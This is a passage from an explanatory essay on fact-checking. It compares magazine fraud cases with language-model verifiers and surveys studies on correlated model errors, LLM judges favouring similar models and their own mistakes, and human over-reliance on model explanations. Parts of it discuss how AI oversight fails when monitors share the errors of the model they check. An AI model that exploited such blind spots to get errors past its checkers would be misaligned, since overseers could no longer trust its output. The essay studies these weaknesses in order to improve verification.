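Der Spiegel changed more afterwards than Rolling Stone did. The checker responsible for Relotius's articles left at his own request, and two of Relotius's former superiors gave up their posts. The magazine set up an office to follow up tips about errors and required reporters to document their research more fully. Fehrle believes that the new rules, if followed, make another such case practically impossible, though she admits that a pessimist might conclude only that faking has become harder. There is some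 reason for that pessimism, since Glass also supplied plenty of documentation.

The Columbia investigators recommended that Rolling Stone consider banning pseudonyms, always check damaging claims with the people concerned, and give those people the details. In its retraction note, which Business Insider quotes, the magazine committed itself to a series of recommendations. But its senior editors told the investigators they saw no need to change their systems, and McPherson insisted that the policies had not failed. Ingram (2015), in *Rolling Stone's rape fiasco*, criticised the magazine for penalising nobody and planning no changes to its editorial process. McPherson may be right that better decisions under the old policies would have been enough, but a policy that lets editors waive the most important phone call gives little protection when they already believe the story.

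### A story that skipped the check

In May 2025 WIRED's website published an article under the name Margaux Blanchard about couples who held their weddings inside video games. According to WIRED's own account, *How WIRED Got Rolled by an AI Freelancer* (2025), the writer aroused suspicion when they couldn't provide the details needed for the company's payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably human. WIRED then investigated further, concluded that the story was made up, and retracted it. Business Insider also removed articles published under the same name.

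WIRED admitted that the article had not had a proper fact-check or a review by a senior editor, although first-time contributors should generally get both. A checker who asked for the couples' phone numbers would probably have exposed the fabrication. The detectors were a poor substitute because they estimate who wrote a text, and a human writer could also have invented the weddings.

Magazines had long checked their websites less thoroughly than their printed pages. In 2017, Bloyd-Peshkin and Sivek asked more than a dozen magazines about this for the Columbia Journalism Review and found that printed articles got a full check and online articles got a spot check at most. WIRED didn't then have the staff to check most of its original online articles, but it reviewed those that might lead to legal trouble. Choosing articles by legal risk makes sense when time is short, but it is unlikely to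 select a cheerful article about weddings, even one with false quotations from invented people, since they can't sue.

### What the failures predict for models

None of these checkers was a language model, so the following predictions are analogies and need testing.

| What went wrong | Prediction for a model verifier | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The writer supplied the evidence (Glass, Relotius) | It catches slips but misses inventions that also appear in the generator's notes | Plant the same error in the text and the notes |
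| People took a plausible story for a proven one (Relotius, Rolling Stone) | It misses more false claims when they are detailed and fit expectations | Compare expected and surprising false versions of the same claim |
| Nobody contacted the other side (Rolling Stone) | It misses false claims that only unpublished evidence could refute | Have a person telephone about a sample of the claims it passed |
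| Somebody overruled a doubt (Rolling Stone, Capote, Moreno) | It flags errors that stay in the text | Count how many correct flags led to a change |
| The text skipped the check (Blanchard) | Errors remain in texts that nobody gives it | Audit a sample of unchecked texts |

The prediction about the writer's evidence already has some support. On JSFactCheckBench, small models judged many more claims to be supported when they also saw the answer that contained them. Planting matching errors would show whether stronger models have a similar weakness. A developer could reduce the risk by having the verifier open the original sources itself and look for at least one source that the generator did not cite.

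Overruled flags and unchecked texts don't affect a verifier's benchmark score, but they do affect what readers see. Suppose that a share *c* of an organisation's false claims goes through the check, that the verifier misses a share *m* of those, and that editors dismiss a share *d* of its correct flags. If nobody else catches any errors, the share of false claims that reaches readers is

1 − *c*(1 − *m*)(1 − *d*).

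If a verifier with a miss rate of 20 per cent checks everything and editors act on every correct flag, 20 per cent of the false claims are published. If 10 per cent of the false claims are in texts the verifier never checks, and editors dismiss a quarter of the correct flags, the share published rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 46 per cent. Halving the miss rate would then lower it only to about 39 per cent, while acting on every correct flag would lower it to 28 per cent.

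In some of these cases, a model might have done better than the checkers. A reader used simple searches to find the errors in the story about the shell, and Moreno found the vigilante's other surname in one night. A model with web search could run similar searches on every article, including those a department has no time to check. It could also have found online that a Swiss magazine stopped working with Relotius in 2014 after a reader noticed inconsistencies in his article about a Finnish hair salon. But no search would have found the Virginia fraternity's membership lists and bank records, which were private, so somebody had to give the fraternity the date and ask.

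## When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

Stephen Glass and Claas Relotius got false claims past their checkers by controlling the evidence. A model verifier can let a false claim through even when nobody is deceiving it, because it may have learned the same mistake as the generator. If both models picked up a popular misconception from the same web pages, the verifier may accept it when the generator writes it.

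### How often two verifiers miss the same claim

*False agreement* occurs when two verifiers accept the same false claim. An editor then sees a claim that has passed two checks.

To work out how often this happens, consider only the false claims in a text, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two verifiers' miss rates. If their misses had nothing to do with each other, both would miss a share *p*₁*p*₂ of the false claims. The *error correlation*, *r*, measures how far the real share, FA, departs from this:

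*r* = (FA − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

It is 0 when misses coincide only as often as chance would produce, and 1 when the two verifiers miss exactly the same claims. Rearranging gives

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If both verifiers miss 10 per cent of false claims, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09*r*:

| Error correlation | False claims that both miss | Share of one verifier's misses that the other catches |
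|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The two middle correlations are averages from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). The lower is for pairs of models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, and the higher is for pairs from the same family.

False agreement cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, because the better verifier missed every claim that both missed. With miss rates of 10 and 5 per cent, false agreement would be 0.5 per cent if the verifiers' errors were independent, and 5 per cent at most.

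The second verifier's accuracy matters as well as its independence. One with a miss rate of 5 per cent and an error correlation of 0.4 leaves 3.1 per cent of false claims undetected, slightly fewer than one with a miss rate of 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.26. The second verifier also adds false alarms. If each verifier flags 10 per cent of the true claims and the editor investigates every flag, the combined false alarm rate is 19 per cent when the errors are independent and about 17 per cent when the false alarms have a correlation of 0.26.

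All of this describes two verifiers judging a fixed list of claims. Checking a generator's text is harder, because the false claims in it are the generator's own mistakes. Suppose each model would answer 10 per cent of questions wrongly if asked directly. The verifier would also be wrong on a share FA/*p*₁ of the generator's mistakes, which is 10 per cent at a correlation of 0, 33 per cent at 0.26 and 42 per cent at 0.36. Testing the verifier on unrelated false claims could therefore give a miss rate of 10 per cent even if it misses a third of this generator's errors. The calculation assumes that when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. If the generator writes 1920 and the verifier wrongly believes 1930, the verifier will still reject the claim.

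### Models that give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, HELM, with 71 models, and one run by Hugging Face, with 349. On HELM, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

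Some of this agreement is expected, because people who write exam questions try to make certain wrong options tempting. But a verifier that chooses the same wrong option as the generator will still miss the error. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same architecture did so about 8 points more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

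Shared mistakes affect models that grade other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the answer key, that model overrated less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had given the same one. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine open models grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They also measured how similarly each judge and each of the 39 models answered multiple-choice versions of the questions. This measure counts only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce, because two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions.

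Language models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This is partly because good models tend to resemble good judges, but the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65 with accuracy held constant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51 per cent.

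Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose among 130 models. They acknowledge that they haven't shown similarity causes the higher marks. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, because precise methods for evaluating free text are still being developed. Both studies cover models that are now old. If the trend has continued, today's models are better at catching each other's careless errors, but a larger share of their remaining errors is common to all of them.

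### Models that check their own answers

The most direct test of a verifier on a generator's real errors comes from medicine. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged its own answers in a new session, without the conversation that had produced them. On average, the models accepted 71.0 per cent of their wrong answers.

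A verifier that accepts nearly everything would also produce a high figure. To rule this out, Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. They then adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were. All six models still accepted their own errors more readily than those of others, with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a verifier that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept 70 to 90 per cent of its own.

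When the models tried again to solve questions they had got wrong, this time with the proposed answer hidden, they repeated the original error, or gave an answer compatible with it, 79.0 per cent of the time. Hiding the answer prevents a model from simply agreeing with it, but the model still has to interpret the same image with the same abilities.

A more specific check helped. Suppose a model places a shadow in the left lung on its first attempt and in the right lung on its second. The procedure puts a neutral question about which side the shadow is on to a fresh copy of the model that has not been shown either answer. A fixed rule then accepts or rejects the original answer based on the copy's reply. This caught 23.9 per cent of the wrong answers that the ordinary check had accepted, but also rejected 12.1 per cent of the correct ones. Because wrong answers were so common, this amounted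 to 2,809 errors caught and 1,064 correct answers lost. A fuller version of the procedure reduced false acceptance more than hiding the answer alone did.

Repeating the ordinary check helped little. When the models used the verifier's comments to revise their answers over five rounds, at most 5.9 per cent of the initially wrong answers on any dataset ended up correct. The rates are a poor guide to how a leading model checks text, because these models have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters and accepted wrong answers much more often on medical images than on everyday ones. The bias toward their own errors is more worrying, because it appeared in all six models.

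### Two models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues studied the simpler case of fixed claims, using 15 open models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters and five datasets. They compared the models' yes-or-no answers with the output of *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With thresholds set so that the two methods classed claims as true equally often, pairs of models both classed 13.3 per cent of false claims as true when they answered directly, compared with 9.1 per cent when probes were used. The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer overall, but their errors were at least as correlated as those of the direct answers.

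Pairing models from different families helped very little. With one type of probe, it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The rise came partly from two families with only one model each, because those models appeared only in mixed pairs and were less accurate than average. Without them, there was no difference with the second type of probe.

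The benefit is small because, by the formula, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 at miss rates of 10 per cent reduces false agreement by only 0.9 percentage points. Individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so an editor learns far more by measuring a particular pair than by knowing which companies made the models.

To measure false agreement, someone normally has to establish which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues describe a contradiction test that finds some false agreement without this step. Each verifier gets two statements, exactly one of which is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A verifier that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two verifiers each accept both statements, they have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is.

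The test misses every case where both verifiers accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. Suppose two verifiers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. If they also both accept the true statement in six of those ten, the test detects six shared errors and misses four. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the test could prove only a minimum of 2 to 11 per cent. The test will find the fewest shared errors when verifiers are consistent, as developers try to make them.

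The pairs of statements also need care, because two statements that look like opposites can both be true. If Alder changed mayors in 2020, a verifier should accept both "Ana Reyes was mayor of Alder in 2020" and "Someone else was mayor of Alder in 2020."

A reviewer who doesn't have time to check every claim that two verifiers accept could start with the ones the verifiers were least sure about. Gorbett and colleagues ranked accepted claims by how close the less certain probe had come to rejecting them. Of the tenth that came closest, 23 per cent were false, compared with 10 per cent of all accepted claims. A reviewer using this method would still miss false claims that both verifiers accepted confidently.

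### Panels of judges

One possible remedy is to add more models to the check. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. On the main dataset, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking whether a source supports a claim. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

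The average error correlation between two judges was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as *k* judges:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many similar judges join the panel. Groups of human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes by the same measure, so people also share errors, but less than the models do.

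A panel of nine models judged 1,000 items. Its majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of them, and the best single model was right on 71.8 per cent. If the models had been independent, with the same individual accuracy, their majority vote would have been right on about 94 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and when they were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel.

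The dataset may exaggerate how many errors the models share. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and if people split 55 to 45, models that side with the minority aren't clearly wrong. In about half the cases where all nine models were wrong, they called a pair of sentences contradictory when most people did not. The models may have used a broader definition of contradiction.

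Correlations between pairs of verifiers can also fail to show how often all the verifiers miss the same claim. Suppose three verifiers each miss 100 of 1,000 false claims, and every pair shares ten misses. That is the number expected by chance, so the error correlation for every pair is zero. If each pair shares a different ten, no false claim gets past all three verifiers, but if every pair shares the same ten, all three miss those claims.

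Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested how often 67 models from 21 providers all fail on the same problem. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, every model was wrong on 17 (5.2 per cent), so no method of voting or of choosing the best model for each problem could have scored above 94.8 per cent. A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations between models had predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3 per cent. Some of the 17 problems may have had faulty answer keys, which would make correct answers look wrong, though this would not explain joint failures on other kinds of task. Chen also found that, at equal quality, combining models that fail on different questions works better than combining repeated answers from one model.

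Judges that work in different ways can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors with the verdicts of three ordinary language models on the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0 per cent), compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if the errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent.

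Using a cheap judge first and sending only its doubtful cases to a more expensive one cut costs. But when the more expensive model was a fast, lower-priced one, this never raised accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Combining verdicts in a jury did no better. The two kinds of judge may be more alike than they seem, since the Decider is itself a modified language model. The human raters may also have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, in which case every judge that took the criteria literally would appear to make the same error.

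### Evidence that a second model helps

Other results look more encouraging. When Peng and colleagues had three leading models check written requirements, on average only 16.1 per cent of two models' errors overlapped for research reports and 20.6 per cent for records of coding work. They attribute the low overlap to each model being too strict or too lenient in its own way.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second model finds errors that the first one misses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, in which 150 errors were planted. Claude, in a fresh session, found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. Together the two models found 85 (56.7 per cent), while two fresh reviews by Claude found a combined 64 (42.7 per cent).

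On the 29 pieces that allowed the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. The mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews may therefore have come from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer rather than its difference from Claude. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude.

The study has other weaknesses. Song is its only author, and the experiment builds on Song's earlier papers. The records of Claude's reviews contain no original model output, and Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Claude's three fresh runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best of them. A program scored which planted errors each reviewer had found, partly by matching Korean keywords, although many of Claude's reviews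 were in English. Nobody checked the program's scoring by hand.

The outside models also raised some false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge. In 136 of 1,995 false alarms, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool as non-existent, possibly because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. A fact-checking model could make the same mistake about a recent event.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use different measures. In Song's main comparison, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. They both missed 65, while chance would have produced 54, so the error correlation is about 0.31. For Peng and colleagues, suppose that overlap means the share of cases where both models erred among those where either did, and that each model was wrong on about 8 per cent of the research-report cases. The correlation is then about 0.2. These figures are close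 to those in studies with gloomier conclusions:

| Study | What the models judged | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Whether research reports met written requirements | About 0.2 (estimated) |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Fixed true and false claims | 0.26 across families, 0.36 within |
| Song | Text and code with planted errors | 0.31 (calculated from the counts) |
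| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Chen | Exam and mathematics questions, 15 models | 0.38 to 0.46 |

If two verifiers each miss 10 per cent of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the second catches 63 per cent of the errors the first misses. The second verifier is therefore worth having, but nearly four times as many errors get past both as would if the verifiers were independent.

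The 60 per cent figure from Kim and colleagues doesn't belong in the table because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. In a yes-or-no check, two verifiers that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the equivalent figure would be 100 per cent for any pair. The very high repetition rates in the studies of medical images and decision models also cover only selected errors, in one case a model's own errors and in the other its most confident ones. An editor should expect a second model to catch many slips but few of the errors that models generally accept as true.

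### Separate programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority output. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

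Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. Each program then ran on the same million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as their separate failure rates would predict, and eight failed together on two of those cases.

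The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, and that testing removes individual slips but leaves shared misconceptions. The second explanation could also apply to a model-written report, because an early check removes the obvious errors and leaves the next verifier with harder ones.

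Some advocates of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misrepresenting it. The original paper concludes that separately written programs may be less reliable together than the theory of independent failures predicts, but it doesn't reject the method, and it warns that the result might not extend to other programs. The question is topical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, language models have cut the cost of producing many versions.

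### Ways to make a check more independent

An organisation can change what the verifier sees, which model does the checking, or whether a model does it at all. Each change removes some of the errors that the writer and checker share, but leaves others.

| Change | What it removes | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | The generator's reasoning and earlier conversation | The model's training, its abilities and the evidence |
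| Another model | Errors peculiar to the first model | Misconceptions common in training text, and the evidence |
| Other evidence | Errors and omissions in the generator's sources | The model's way of reading, and any common origin of the sources |
| A person | Errors peculiar to language models | Human misconceptions, and any evidence taken from the model |
| Ordinary software | Misreading and guessing in exact checks | Errors in the data that the software receives |

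Checking in a fresh session takes almost no extra effort, but the evidence that it helps is weak. In Song's experiment, Claude scored 28.6 in a fresh session and 27.1 in the session where it had written the text, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines errors found and false alarms avoided. Chance could explain the difference. Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict removes some random variation, but Peng and colleagues found little gain after three to five votes, because more votes can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

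Another model is most useful as a checker when it is also good at verifying. But if it reads only the generator's notes, it can be misled as easily as the checkers at The New Republic were.

New evidence can correct errors that every model shares. If all the available models have learned the wrong date for the reopening of Alder's swimming pool, adding another model won't help, but the town's annual report might. The test with medical images suggests a way to use the report. Suppose the generator dates the reopening to 2021 and another source gives 2022. The verifier could give a fresh model the report and ask only when the pool reopened, so that the model has no proposed answer to agree with, then compare its answer with both dates. Nobody seems to have tested this version on written reports, and it would fail if the annual report got its date from the same mistaken source.

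A person can also gather new evidence, for example by calling the town hall. As in an audit, the person should judge the claim before seeing the verifier's verdict.

Ordinary software is the most independent option for the few things it can check. A program that looks up a DOI or adds a column of figures doesn't depend on what a language model learned in training. But if a model copies the figures wrongly from a table, the total will be wrong even if the program adds correctly. Two programs can also contain the same fault, as the anti-missile experiment showed.

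An organisation can extend its ordinary audit to measure how much a second verifier adds. Suppose a person has identified 100 false claims in past reports. The first verifier missed 20 of them, and the second missed 15, including 9 that the first had also missed. If their errors were independent, we would expect only 3 shared misses; here the correlation between their errors is about 0.42. The second verifier caught 11 of the first one's 20 misses, or 55 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 34 to 74 per cent.

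The false claims in such a test should include the generator's real errors. A person who plants errors by changing names and dates may leave out the misconceptions that models share, which would make the two verifiers look more independent than they are. To find those misconceptions, somebody has to check a random sample of the claims that both verifiers accepted against evidence that neither model supplied.

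## Combining human checkers with models

A person can catch errors that every available model makes, but nobody has time to check every claim in every model-written report. There are two main ways to divide the work. *Routing* sends each claim to a person or a model, depending on which will probably judge it better. *Assistance* shows a person some of the model's work, such as the sources it found or its verdict, before the person judges the claim. The danger of assistance is *over-reliance*, which means accepting a wrong judgement because the model gave it.

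### Sending the doubtful claims to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both methods at Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

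The verifier was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. The verifier's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority.

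The verifier was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences. The human raters came from Prolific, a site that pays members of the public to take part in studies. Individually they were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6 per cent of the sentences. (An appendix gives 84.7 per cent for the majority vote, which is still below the verifier.)

On 280 sentences, however, the verifier's confidence was 62 per cent or less. It was right on only 60.5 per cent of these, while the majority of raters were right on 71.3 per cent. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human verdicts for these sentences and the verifier's for the rest. The arithmetic is:

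- The verifier alone gets about 1,682 sentences right (0.877 × 1,918).
- About 169 of those are among the doubtful 280 (0.605 × 280).
- People get about 200 of the 280 right (0.713 × 280).
- With routing, the total is 1,682 − 169 + 200 = 1,713, or 89.3 per cent of 1,918.

Routing thus corrected about 30 more verdicts than it made wrong. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, and raters completed about 25 ratings an hour, so the 280 sentences took roughly 61 hours of human work, or about two hours for each additional correct verdict.

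Of the 205 wrong verdicts left after routing, about 125 were on sentences that the system would never have sent to a person, because the verifier was confident. Routing by confidence doesn't catch an error when the model repeats the same misconception in all 50 runs.

The gain may also be smaller on new text. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 per cent threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, and had no separate set to test it on.

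### Showing people the evidence

In the next experiment, Jain and colleagues divided new and returning raters into ten groups. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the verifier's output. The table shows the percentage accuracy of individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences. The figure marked "about" is calculated from the other two in its row.

| What raters saw | When the verifier was right | When the verifier was wrong | All 280 sentences |
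|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the verifier | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| Quotations, explanations and verdicts | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

Raters who saw everything in the last row did best when the verifier was right and worst when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Raters also relied too much on the verifier when they saw its verdict and a confidence score but no evidence. When they saw only the verdict, their accuracy fell on cases the verifier got wrong, but the drop was small enough to be chance.

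The quotations alone helped when the verifier was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A quotation can be useful even if the model draws the wrong conclusion from it, because the rater can read it and reach a different one, much as a magazine checker does with a writer's sources.

Raters who saw the verifier's explanations and verdicts followed wrong ones even though the display warned them in several places that the information could be misleading. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not prevent this over-reliance either. Another group saw two sets of output, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and one with arguments that it was inaccurate. These raters did not over-rely on the verifier, but they were no more accurate than unaided raters, possibly because they had so much to read.

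Jain and colleagues then repeated the version with search results and quotations, this time using enough raters for a majority vote. Sending the doubtful sentences to these raters raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent when they went to unaided people. But the assisted raters had an advantage in experience, because the new run was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the 89.3 per cent came from the first experiment.

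A third round suggests that this mattered. By then, unaided raters were individually right on 82.7 per cent of all sentences, up from 75.1. Routing sentences to them gave 90.3 per cent accuracy, and routing to raters who saw evidence gave 90.5. Much of the apparent gain from evidence may therefore have come from practice. On the doubtful sentences, showing these more practised raters the full output, including the confidence score, lowered their accuracy from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent.

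### How explanations persuade

Si and colleagues had already noted the danger of convincing explanations in their 2024 paper, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of that work, retrieved passages avoided over-reliance, and showing people the case for and against a claim reduced it but made them more likely to reject good advice.

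*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some also saw fact-checks written by ChatGPT 3.5. The model correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the true ones. It called four true headlines false and expressed uncertainty about the other 13.

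The ChatGPT checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by about 13 percentage points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points. Checks written by people improved discernment (belief in true headlines minus belief in false ones) by 18 points. ChatGPT's advice on true headlines was mostly useless, so this comparison doesn't show that readers ignore good advice from a machine.

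A more recent experiment is closer to checking citations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check answers that a model had extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Participants saw the whole article, three relevant passages from it, or another model's explanation.

Overall accuracy differed too little for the researchers to rule out chance, but the kinds of error were very different. If *A* is the share of answers that people accepted and *C* is the share they judged correctly, the miss rate is

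(*A* − *C* + 0.3) / 0.6.

This gives approximate rates of misses and false alarms for each group:

| What participants saw | Answers accepted | Judged correctly | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% | 9% | 46 |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% | 16% | 33 |
| Model's explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 60% | 2% | 25 |

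People who read the explanation were the fastest, but they missed more than half of the errors. The test was somewhat unfair to explanations, because the model was instructed to justify each answer, while participants were told that the model would check it. An explanation from a model instructed to look for errors might do less harm. People with only three passages, meanwhile, tended to reject too many of the answers that summarised several parts of an article.

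### A larger study with less benefit

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reported a much broader test, with 3,957 items and 416 raters. Rishub Jain, a lead author of the DeepMind study, also led this project. Raters answered factual questions and judged whether a model was being deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a dangerous task, or which of two replies a user had preferred.

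Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3 per cent of the items, and the most common answer among three unaided people was right on 62.5 per cent. They often failed on different items:

| Outcome | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% |
| Only the people right | 12.7% |
| Only the model right | 15.5% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% |

A router that always chose the right answer when one was available would score 78.0 per cent (65.3 + 12.7). People also complemented the models better than a second model did. On the test items, a perfect choice between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 74.9 per cent, while a perfect choice between either model and people would have scored 78 or 79 per cent.

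A real router has to predict whether the human or the model is right. It gains when it replaces a model error with a correct human answer, and loses when it replaces a correct model answer with a human error. Here, a router that made 40 per cent of the useful corrections would gain 5.1 points, but it would lose all of that gain if it also replaced a third of the answers that only the model had right.

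Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. For each, they used the score of whichever routing rule did best on the test items. Even so, routing was on average 0.3 points worse than using only the people or only the model, whichever was better. Sonnet's stated confidence was only a moderate guide to whether its answer was right. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

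Routing did help on some factual questions. On FACTS, a set of questions that require searching the web, Sonnet scored 81.2 per cent alone and up to 86.2 per cent when a router could replace its answers with those of unaided people. Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.2 per cent alone, and routing improved that by at most 0.4 points. A better model leaves people fewer errors to correct, and a router has to find those errors among more correct answers.

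Assistance made people less useful as a check on the model. In one version, raters saw up to three possible answers with a short argument for each, in random order and without confidence scores. On items that Sonnet had got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. On items that Sonnet had got right, it rose by 7.3 points. The overall change was therefore

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points.

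Overall accuracy fell only from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent, even though the raters were correcting far fewer of the model's errors. In the previous section's terms, the raters' errors had become more correlated with the model's.

In the other version, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but human accuracy on items that Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. The answer was Nicolas Winding Refn. The three assisted raters each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and arrived at a different wrong director. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters never saw it.

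### Why the results differ

The two studies disagree less about assistance than their main results suggest. Jain and colleagues found that quotations helped and that explanations with verdicts caused over-reliance. Shi and colleagues tested only assistance that proposed answers, so their result supports the finding about over-reliance but doesn't test whether quotations help.

The assistants in the later study also had no web search, even when the model answering alone had it. This was a serious handicap on FACTS, where the version with three possible answers lowered human accuracy by 26.3 points. Raters were shown a list of guesses when they could have looked up the answer. Jain and colleagues' verifier, by contrast, had searched the web before the raters saw anything.

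The routing results are harder to reconcile. Jain and colleagues used a verifier trained for a single task and measured its confidence over dozens of runs. Shi and colleagues used general models on eight kinds of task, with five answers per item. They also fitted their routing rules on separate items where they could, which is a stricter test than choosing the threshold on the sentences used for the final score.

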